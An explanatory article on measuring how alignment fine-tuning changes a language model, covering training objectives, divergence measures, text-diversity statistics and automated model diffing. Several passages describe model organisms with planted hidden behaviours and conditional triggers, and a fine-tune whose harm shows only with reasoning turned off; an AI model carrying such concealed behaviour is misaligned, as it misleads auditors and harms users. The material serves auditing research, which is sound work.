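# Measuring how far alignment fine-tuning moves a language model, from its outputs to its internal representations

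## What is being compared when a model is fine-tuned for alignment?

Alignment fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model to be an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. This training turns the *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, into the *tuned model*. Developers care how much the training changed the model because they hope it can still do what it did before, and auditors care because they worry that the training also altered behaviour nobody meant to change. Researchers compare the texts the two models write, the probabilities behind those texts, the intermediate values the models compute and their stored parameters, and these comparisons often give different answers about how much the model changed.

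A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token (either the most probable one or a random draw), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the scores through a stack of *layers*, each of which takes in a vector of numbers for every token and outputs a new one. These vectors are the *activations*, and they depend on the text the model is reading. The *weights* are the stored numbers, often billions, that determine what each layer does to its input. Training changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations, logits and probabilities the model computes for a given text.

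The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes off topic, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which was fine-tuned from that base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Both models give the correct name, but their outputs otherwise look very different.

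### What the training optimises

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in an answer given the tokens before it. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the prompt, so the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. A *chat template* wraps each example in special markers that show whose turn it is. Training takes smaller steps than in pretraining. Lambert reports that OLMo 2, an open model, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times lower.

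Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, developers add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the checkpoint where RLHF began. Training maximises

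E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the model in training, π_ref the reference and β the price of moving. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another: KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, in units called nats. The order matters. The penalty here averages over what the model in training would say, so it is a *reverse* KL; averaging over what the earlier model would say gives the *forward* KL.

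The ideal solution to this problem has a closed form, in which each answer's probability under the reference is multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.3 above another improves its odds against that answer by a factor of e³, or about 20. A small KL after RLHF is also partly a result of the training objective, which penalizes every nat of divergence from the reference.

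Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It takes stored pairs, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, and lowers the loss

−log σ( β · [ log π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two shifts counts. Suppose β is 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen answer falls from −40 to −45, and that of the rejected answer falls from −42 to −60. The bracket is then −5 + 18 = 13, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.24. By its own standard the training has gone well, and it has made the preferred answer about 150 times less likely than before. Lambert treats this as one of DPO's core issues; some researchers think the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

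### Four levels of comparison

The comparisons a researcher can make depend first on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (seeing some internals, such as sampling probabilities or activations) and white-box access (seeing everything, including the weights).

| Level | What one compares | Access needed, for both models | Main cost |
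|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Answers to the same prompts | Black-box | Generating many answers and judging them |
| Probabilities | Next-token distributions on the same text | Grey-box: logits or probabilities | One pass of each model over the text |
| Activations | Vectors at chosen layers on the same text | Grey-box, in practice usually the weights | Storage, and often an extra network to interpret the vectors |
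| Weights | Tuned matrices minus base matrices | White-box, identical architecture | Little computing; hard to interpret |

Comparing text requires the least access to the models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a version that needs only an API. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Another language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, and software clusters those lists into a few hypotheses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. But companies often keep the base model private, in which case an outsider with only chat access can compare two tuned releases with each other but not with their base models.

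One level down, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the base model's logits from the tuned model's at each position of a text. The two models must share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, but the method doesn't require access to their layers. Activations take up more space. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, produces about 260 kilobytes per token, or about 260 gigabytes per million tokens. Comparing weights requires no text, which removes one source of arbitrariness, but subtracting them doesn't alone show which inputs would reveal the change.

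### Why the levels disagree

Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, if a hidden unit passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, doubling the weights leading into it and halving the weights leading out changes the unit's activation but leaves the network's output the same for every input. Swapping two units along with their connections also leaves the output unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that this is why most scores for comparing activations ignore the order of the units, and many ignore rotations too. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a more drastic change, in which each model's hidden states go through a random invertible map while its input–output function stays fixed, and the agreement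 between the models' outputs remains the same.

Fine-tuning starts from the base weights and takes small steps, so it is unlikely to end at a relabelled copy of the base model. The symmetries matter more when comparing models trained separately. Still, they mean that a given distance in the weights does not correspond to a fixed distance in behaviour.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But similar outputs don't imply similar activations. They don't even guarantee similar outputs on other prompts, since the test prompts may have been easy.

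A small change in a model's token probabilities can change its text a lot, and a large one can leave the text the same, because the model writes one token at a time and each choice conditions the rest. Suppose the first token of an answer to a borderline request is either "Sure", with probability 0.51, or "Sorry", with 0.49, and fine-tuning swaps the two figures. The KL divergence at that position is only 0.0008 nats, but if the software always takes the most probable token, the user now gets a refusal instead of a full answer. Now suppose that "Sure" falls from 0.99 to 0.60 and "Sorry" takes up the rest. The forward KL is about 0.46 nats, more than 500 times as large, yet the software still picks "Sure". The mismatch is smaller under random sampling, where the swap in the first case raises the share of answers that open with a refusal by only two percentage points. A measurement on texts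 therefore depends on how the software picks tokens, unlike a measurement on the full probabilities.

Fine-tuning can also change the logits substantially while rarely changing the sampled text. Kocher and colleagues build on the idea that a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may raise the score of the token "cake" in contexts unrelated to baking. If the token's probability at some position rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its logit rises by about 4.6, which is a large shift, but the word would still appear on average only once in ten thousand samples at that position.

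Activations and weights can also change most in different places. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) measures the overlap between the 1 per cent of channels (single coordinates of the model's vectors) where activations differ most between two models and the 1 per cent where weights changed most. In three model pairs derived from LLaMA 2, the overlap varied with the fine-tuning objective and procedure, and the size of the weight update did not simply explain the large activation differences.

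### Changed from what, on which prompts, and compared with what?

How far a model has moved depends on the starting point, and modern training recipes have several possible ones. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later recipes, went through SFT on roughly 10,000 examples and then RLHF. One can compare the final model with the pretrained base or with the SFT checkpoint, and the KL penalty in training uses the SFT checkpoint. A developer could therefore truthfully report a small KL for a model that is far from its base, if most of the change happened during SFT. Later recipes add stages. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The distances between stages need not add up to the distance from the base, since a later stage can undo part of an earlier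 one.

Sometimes a model's ancestry is unclear. Starling Beta began as OpenChat, a chat model that another organisation had already tuned. Xiaomi put MiMo-V2-Flash through general SFT, then trained specialist models for separate domains. The final model took its initial weights from a single checkpoint but learned its behaviour from all the specialists.

The measured difference also depends on the prompts. Kocher and colleagues found that ordinary English web text was enough for most of the models they studied, but when a behaviour depended on the language of the query, a multilingual collection brought out more of it. The chat template also affects the comparison. If the prompts include it, the base model has to read markers it saw rarely or never in pretraining, which causes some of the measured difference. Leaving it out takes the tuned model away from the format it was trained on. Neither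 format is neutral, so a study should report which one it used and preferably try both.

Even once the checkpoint and prompts are settled, a distance means little on its own. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline". They show that common scores stay well above zero for unrelated activations, and that the excess grows with the width of the vectors relative to the number of inputs. Without correction, centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score from 0 to 1, is about 0.8 for two sets of random vectors that are 4,096 numbers wide and compared on 1,000 inputs. To get a baseline, they repeatedly shuffle the inputs of one model to remove any real correspondence, recompute the score each time, and check whether the original score is clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

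This is a *null comparison*, the same measurement made where the thing of interest is absent. Shuffling is the right null for asking whether two models have anything in common, but it is far too weak a baseline for comparing a base model with its own tuned version. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that magnitude-based weight-similarity scores are close to 1 for every post-training variant of the same base, whichever method produced it, so a score of 0.99 would not be evidence that a particular fine-tune changed the model little.

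A stricter null is the amount of movement that any fine-tuning would cause. To estimate it, one can repeat the training with a different random seed, or fine-tune the same base model on the same amount of bland data. For texts, even comparing a model with itself gives a useful baseline, because two random samples from one model also differ. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) studies a model that makes decisions and writes no text. One fine-tune ended up 6.34 away from the released weights, which is under half a per cent of their norm of 1,427. Its sibling fine-tunes were between 6.5 and 7.5 away from it. Most people would call 6.34 tiny compared with the norm but substantial compared with the distances to the siblings.

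### Intended change, forgetting and side effects

A null can be used to judge how large a change is, but not whether it is desirable. Some changes are the purpose of the training, such as answering questions and declining certain requests. Others may be *forgetting*, a drop in performance on tasks the base model could do. The performance that remains on those tasks is the model's *retention*. A *side effect* is a change in behaviour that the training was not meant to produce. A single fine-tune can produce all of these. Lambert cites a 2023 note by Alibaba's Qwen team reporting that DPO improved their models' results in human preference evaluation but worsened them on benchmarks.

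Sorting a change into these categories requires a stated aim. If the base model could write malware and the tuned model refuses, its score on a malware test drops, but no one would call that forgetting. Changes in length are harder to classify. Lambert shows answers to the same question about RLHF from two training stages of Tülu 3 70B. After SFT alone, the model wrote four paragraphs of prose; after DPO, it gave similar information at greater length, in numbered lists with bold headings. Raters on average like longer answers, so preference training tends to reward length whether or not the developer wanted it. The added length is an intended change if the developer wanted thorough answers, but a side effect if they only wanted accurate ones.

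Predicting which abilities a model will retain after fine-tuning is a different task from predicting side effects. People can list the abilities in advance and test them with benchmarks, and an average over many prompts suits this task well. Side effects may appear where nobody thought to look. If a fine-tune causes bad behaviour on one prompt in 5,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts misses it about four times in five, and even when the sample catches it, the average barely moves. A distance that predicts benchmark losses very well could therefore be useless for predicting side effects. Similarly, a method that finds one suspicious token among a hundred thousand doesn't show whether the model has retained an ability such as algebra.

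## What can be learned by comparing the texts that two models write?

The cheapest comparison counts the words that two answers share. Most overlap scores work with *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, checks a candidate text against a reference text. It takes the share of the candidate's single words that the reference also contains (p₁), then the same share for runs of two, three and four words (p₂ to p₄), and combines them:

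BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate, and the first factor lowers the score if the candidate is shorter. ROUGE comes from summarisation research and originally measured the reverse, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. Many tools now report the harmonic mean of the two shares. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

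*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *Embedding similarity* uses a separate network to turn each text into a single vector, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts.

Suppose a user has lost a key and wants to open a lock. Answer A is "I cannot help you open this lock without a key." Answer B is "I can help you open this lock without a key." Answer C is "Sorry, but that is a request we must decline." A and B differ in one word out of ten, while A and C share only the word "a".

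| Score | A and B (a refusal and a compliance) | A and C (two refusals) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.78 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0 |
| Edit distance in words | 1 | 10 |

All of these scores rank the pairs in the wrong order for anyone who wants to know whether fine-tuning changed what the model will help with. An embedding model is more likely to match A with C, because it is trained to give paraphrases similar embeddings. But A and B are both about helping someone open the same lock, so their cosine similarity may well also be high.

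Researchers who care about refusals therefore usually sort answers into categories and compare the rates. This method has its own problems, which are worst for base models. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports two safety scores for the base model Llama 3.1 8B on adversarial prompts. String matching, which looks for typical refusal phrases, found refusals in 16.9 per cent of answers, while a judge model scored 49.1 per cent as safe. The gap of about 32 points comes from incoherent or repetitive answers, which contain no refusal but are harmless. Since tuned models rarely produce such text, the choice of scorer could change the apparent effect of alignment training by tens of points.

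### How much does a model differ from itself?

For texts, the null comparison sets the overlap between two models against the overlap within each. For every prompt, one can draw several answers from both models and average three similarities: between two base answers (s_BB), between two tuned answers (s_TT), and between one of each (s_BT). The gap is

G = ½(s_BB + s_TT) − s_BT

If the score is embedding similarity and every vector has length 1, G equals half the squared distance between the average base vector and the average tuned vector, so it is zero when the two models write from the same distribution. Suppose s_BB is 0.60, s_TT is 0.80 and s_BT is 0.65. G is then 0.05, but someone who compared s_BT only with s_BB would miss the difference, because tuned answers resemble base answers more than base answers resemble one another. To check whether 0.05 is more than noise, one can split the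 base model's samples in half and compute G between the halves. All three similarities are also worth reporting, because two models can have the same average vector while one is much more repetitive than the other.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) uses numeric ratings to compare the differences between models with the differences between runs of the same model. Two runs of the same model on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Different models mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The exception was a pair of settings of Claude Opus, which differed by 0.38, about as much as two runs of the same setting. Without the repeated runs, this would have looked like a modest but real difference between the settings.

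Comparing only the final answers avoids some of the noise in comparing full responses. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, counting how often the two versions of each model disagreed. On a task about counting "happy numbers", 67.6 per cent of GPT-4's answers changed. The average length of its responses also fell from about 2,160 characters to 10, so a word-overlap score would have been close to zero even when both versions gave the same number.

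Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that Chen and colleagues also recorded how often an unchanged version disagreed with itself (2.8 and 7.0 per cent), and calls this the closest published counterpart of his null test. In that test, he compared two independent samples from one model and found a difference of zero, as expected. He also found that most of the noise in his measurements came from the tested model's variability, and less from the AI judge that scored it. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore add more questions before paying for a better judge.

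### Alignment training measured by word overlap

Few studies have used overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE to compare a base model's texts with those of its tuned version. Papers on fine-tuning usually use these scores to compare a model's answer with a fixed reference. *LSSF* (2026), a paper on restoring safety after fine-tuning, uses them this way to check that a model still answers medical questions well. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months by its ROUGE scores against reference answers. Such scores can show that a model got better or worse at matching the reference, but two versions with equal scores may still write very different texts.

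Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) come closest to a direct measurement in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They sampled five answers per question from Llama 2 7B and from Llama 2 Chat, reduced each answer to its distinct word stems, and computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of answers (the number of stems found in both divided by the number found in either). On 434 questions about contested topics, the average similarity between two answers from the same model was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. On 50 open-ended questions from another dataset, the averages were 0.11 and 0.34, respectively.

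Lake and colleagues then tested how closely the base model could imitate the chat model through prompting alone, without any training. Their best prompt included example questions with the chat model's answers, plus a short summary of the answer to imitate. On open-ended questions, the base model's answers had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's, compared with 0.34 between the chat model's own answers. On contested questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. They take this as evidence that alignment training mostly selects behaviour that the base model already had.

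The result is suggestive, but the comparison favors the base model. It compares the best of five base samples with the average similarity between chat samples, and the summary in the prompt already contains much of the content. The result shows that the base model can write text like the chat model's, but not that it would do so often, which is what a user would notice.

Differences in answer length complicate all of these numbers. On the contested questions, the average answer grew from 37 words to 412 after tuning. If a short answer has 30 distinct stems and a long one has 200, their Jaccard similarity can't exceed 0.15, even if the long answer contains every stem in the short one. A low overlap between a base model and its tuned version may therefore be mostly due to the tuned model's longer answers.

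### The loss of variety

Statistics on text are much better at detecting a loss of variety, such as the rise in self-similarity that Lake and colleagues measured, than at detecting a change of policy.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, drew 100 continuations for each of 80 short prompts from base models and from versions tuned with RLHF. They sampled the base models more narrowly, so that both groups used about the same number of distinct n-grams overall. Despite this overall variety, the most common 10-gram for a prompt appeared in 60 per cent of the RLHF outputs on average, and about a quarter of the outputs shared a 25-gram, roughly a sentence. When they lined up the outputs with a tool for aligning biological sequences, they found the same long phrases in the same order, with freer text in between.

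Later work relied more on embeddings. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended questions. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. By comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

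A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme next to random pairs of answers, but those pairs mostly answer different questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, made of pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the convergence remains, but much of it comes simply from answering the same question in the same register. High similarity among chat models also doesn't show that alignment training caused it. Testing that requires the base models' scores on the same prompts.

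Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) make that comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They use Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured semantic variety as the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line answers directly. The table gives the percentage of the base model's variety that remained after each stage.

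| Training line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | 93 |

The two Olmo lines lost variety mainly at different training stages. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 points, which fits the common view that preference training is to blame. In the Think line, almost all of the loss came during SFT, on reasoning traces written by only two teacher models. The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and regained variety from SFT on broader data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that SFT can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and dataset. The Olmo results cover one model family at one size, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to others, but the results do show that no single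 training method is always responsible.

The choice of statistic also affects the conclusion here. On a creative-writing task, the Think model's embedding variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a score based on the number of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The tuned model wrote more similar stories in more varied words, so a researcher with only the n-gram score would have reported that alignment training made the model more diverse.

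The mathematics of preference training gives a reason to expect it to narrow the range of text a model writes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyses the case where raters disagree about which of two answers is better. If a share p of raters prefers the first answer, the standard reward model gives it an advantage of log(p/(1 − p)). The ideal RLHF solution then multiplies the first answer's odds by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. For example, if the reference model uses two synonyms equally often, 60 per cent of raters prefer the first, and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the trained model uses the first word 98 per cent of the time. If only 52 per cent of raters prefer it, the model still uses it 69 per cent of the time.

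Whether the loss of variety is bad depends on what was lost. A base model loses nothing useful if it stops giving many different wrong answers to a sum. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct answers, for tasks where a program can check them. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, less than 10 per cent of the drop remained, so nearly all of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On mathematics, 57 to 64 per cent of the drop remained, and on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 83 per cent remained.

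Open-ended questions have no such filter. Lake and colleagues found that the information missing from the chat model's answers was mostly unhelpful, and that one chat answer often covered points spread over several base answers. On the contested questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. A user who reads one chat answer may see more perspectives than in one base answer, even though 100 users would see nearly the same text.

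Measuring variety under a neutral prompt also doesn't show whether the model can still produce the alternatives on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this by training models towards one side of cultural-value questions, for example individualism over collectivism. Within a small part of the first pass through the data, the trained side dominated the default answers to nearly all held-out questions. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. Most of these failures came from not recognising which answer matched the requested view, and only a small share came from outright refusal. The experiment shows a possible mechanism, but not how much today's assistants have lost, because deployed models go through much more mixed training. It also suggests that any measurement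 of variety could easily be extended by asking for the missing view and checking whether the model can write it.

### Letting a language model describe the differences

None of these statistics would reveal that a model had started to put its answers in tables, unless someone thought to count tables. To find differences that nobody chose in advance to measure, researchers increasingly have another language model read both sets of answers and describe what changed. The simplest version is the list-and-cluster method from the previous section, which yields hypotheses such as "the tuned model gives shorter answers".

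The main alternative uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many, which people can try to interpret. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs both models' answers through a third model and uses an SAE with 65,536 features to identify which features are active in each answer. Features that are active in many of one model's answers and few of the other's become hypotheses about how the models differ. The method needs activations only from the third model, so it still compares texts and works on closed models, unlike a crosscoder, which learns from the activations of both compared models. Generating hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much, and the SAE's hypotheses had larger average differences in frequency between the two models.

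*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, argues that a difference in frequency mixes up how often a hypothesis applies with how reliably it points to the right model. Suppose one hypothesis applies to 4 per cent of answer pairs and is always right, while another applies to every pair and is right 52 per cent of the time. Both give a net difference of 4 points, but the first describes a rare and reliable behaviour and the second is barely better than chance. To test generalisation, the paper therefore uses a judge model to check each hypothesis on 500 new prompts and measures two things separately. *Frequency* is the share of pairs to which the hypothesis applies, and *accuracy* is the share of those in which it points to the right model. Three other language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis is, on a scale from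 1 to 5.

The two methods scored about equally on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the language-model method consistently gave more abstract descriptions. When the researchers compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, since a direct count showed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. A variant that looked for the tokens with the largest KL divergence between two models also found mostly formatting differences.

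A test on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour, shows why accuracy and frequency should be reported separately. The model was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of 3.4 per cent, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the language-model method detected that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68 after fine-tuning.

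### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts limits what any of these methods can find. In an informal 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead had a language model write its own prompts to find a systematic difference between two other models. This *diffing agent* could draw up to five samples per prompt from each model, and had at most ten turns to form a hypothesis and try to disprove it. The team told it to assume at first that the models were identical, and to check how much each model's responses varied between samples. They ran it 50 times per pair of models, each time from a different starting prompt.

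Some of the findings would be hard to anticipate when designing a benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. Asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male protagonists and repeatedly named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both gender and name. Another model picked these highlights from nearly 50 findings per pair of models, and the team confirmed them with spot checks.

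As a null comparison, the team ran the agent on two copies of the same model and reported a low rate of false findings. This check is essential because an agent that tests one idea after another will eventually find a difference that is due to chance. The agent's instructions set a 5 per cent significance level, and even if it followed them perfectly, 50 runs on identical models would produce two or three false findings on average.

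The team also planted differences by giving one model a hidden instruction that applied only under certain conditions. The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. In one success, the model was instructed to reply in French to prompts under 30 words, and the agent reported that it did so for English prompts under about 175 characters. In another test, a spelling mistake in the prompt triggered British spelling, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained one. One run missed this behaviour and instead reported a difference in how the models gave their names. The trigger can matter as much to an auditor as the behaviour, because it determines who will encounter the behaviour. With subtler planted behaviours, such as answers 10 per cent longer than usual, the agent almost always did better than one that could see only the altered model.

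Both diffing approaches failed to find the trained behaviour in the same model organism, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The agent reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and plainer answers and no longer added reminders that it was an AI. Kempf and colleagues' two methods also found shorter, worse answers. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the fine-tuning.

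The two teams explain the failure differently. DeepMind's team attributes it to the model organism, whose side effects were more conspicuous than the behaviour it was built to have. Kempf and colleagues point out that few of their prompts could have elicited the model's assumption, and that even those did so rarely and inconsistently. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it. Both explanations seem right, and both problems can also affect real audits. A real fine-tune can have one conspicuous side effect and one subtle one, and a question such as what to wear to a wedding only helps an auditor who already suspects what it will reveal. An auditor with access to the logits can also exaggerate the difference between the models before sampling (logit amplification), which makes rare behaviour easier to detect.

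Sometimes a model's settings matter more than the prompt. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful examples. With reasoning on, the answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters, and the difference was visible at 90 per cent. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Measurements of the model's internal activations changed with the harmful share throughout. An auditor who compared only the default outputs would have passed a model that gives worse answers when an operator turns off reasoning to save money.

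## How far do the next-token probabilities move, and where in an answer?

Researchers who can read a model's next-token probabilities can run the base and fine-tuned models over the same text and compare their probabilities at each position. They can then measure how the probability of a rare token changed without waiting for that token to appear in a sample.

### Four distances between two lists

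Suppose that the next token can only be "Sure", "Sorry" or "Well". The base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The two KL divergences are

forward KL(base‖tuned) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 1.08 nats

reverse KL(tuned‖base) = 0.1 log(0.1/0.7) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.91 nats

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½(0.6 + 0.6 + 0) = 0.6. It equals the amount of probability that moved between tokens: fine-tuning took 0.6 away from "Sure" and gave it to "Sorry". *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JS) compares each list with the average of the two, M = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1):

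JS = ½ KL(base‖M) + ½ KL(tuned‖M) = ½(0.208 + 0.237) ≈ 0.22 nats

The choice between these measures matters most when a probability gets close to zero. Suppose further training lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.1 to 0.0001 and raises the probability of "Sorry" by the same amount.

| Measure | "Sure" at 0.1 | "Sure" at 0.0001 | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.08 | 5.90 | No limit |
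| Reverse KL | 0.91 | 1.35 | No limit |
| Total variation | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.69 (log 2) |

The further training changes about one in ten samples from the tuned model, and total variation rises by the same amount. Forward KL rises more than fivefold because it averages over the base model's distribution, which gives "Sure" a probability of 70 per cent. Forward KL is therefore more sensitive to tokens the tuned model has stopped producing, while reverse KL is more sensitive to tokens it has started producing.

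*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) uses JS rather than KL because JS is symmetric and has an upper limit, which keeps a few extreme positions from dominating an average. JS also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. This happens often because researchers short of memory keep only the most probable tokens and treat the rest as having zero probability.

All four measures give little weight to tokens that are improbable under both models. When fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the reverse KL at that position is less than 0.0004 nats, despite the large shift in the logit. The measures therefore suit a question about typical behaviour but not a search for traces of an unknown fine-tune.

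### From one token to a whole answer

A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log-ratio between two models is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over answers y that the tuned model writes to a prompt x gives

KL(tuned‖base) = average over y from the tuned model of Σ_t KL( tuned(·|x, y_<t) ‖ base(·|x, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the part of the answer before position t. The per-token divergences therefore add up to the divergence between whole answers, but only if the right model writes the text. For the forward KL, the two distributions swap places and the base model has to write the answers.

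The choice of text can change the result a lot. Suppose an answer has two tokens and opens with "No" or "Yes". The tuned model opens with "No" 90 per cent of the time and the base model half the time, which gives a reverse KL of 0.37 nats at the first position. After "No", the two models have identical next-token probabilities, and after "Yes", their reverse KL is 2 nats. On the tuned model's own text, the total is 0.37 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.57 nats. Averaging the same per-token values over the base model's text gives 0.37 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.37 nats, which is not the KL between the two models' answers in either direction. It may still usefully describe how the models differ on that text.

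The sum also grows with the length of the answer. Even an average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 400 tokens, so an answer of that length from the tuned model is typically about 500 million times more probable under the tuned model than under the base model. Studies that compare training methods usually report the average per token, because otherwise the method that produces the longest answers would tend to seem to change the model the most.

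There are too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate the KL from samples. The simplest estimate is the average of log tuned(y) − log base(y) over answers drawn from the tuned model. It needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens and is correct on average, but it is noisy. In the three-token example, a draw of "Sorry" contributes +1.39 and a draw of "Sure" contributes −1.95, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the KL is never negative. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position removes the noise from sampling that position's token, but not the noise from sampling the tokens before it.

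Another common estimator averages r − 1 − log r, where r is the base model's probability for the sampled token divided by the tuned model's. This quantity is never negative and has the same average as the simple estimate. Training software often labels it "low-variance", which is true when the two models are close. In the three-token example the models are far apart, and this estimator has a slightly larger standard deviation than the simple one (1.06 against 1.04).

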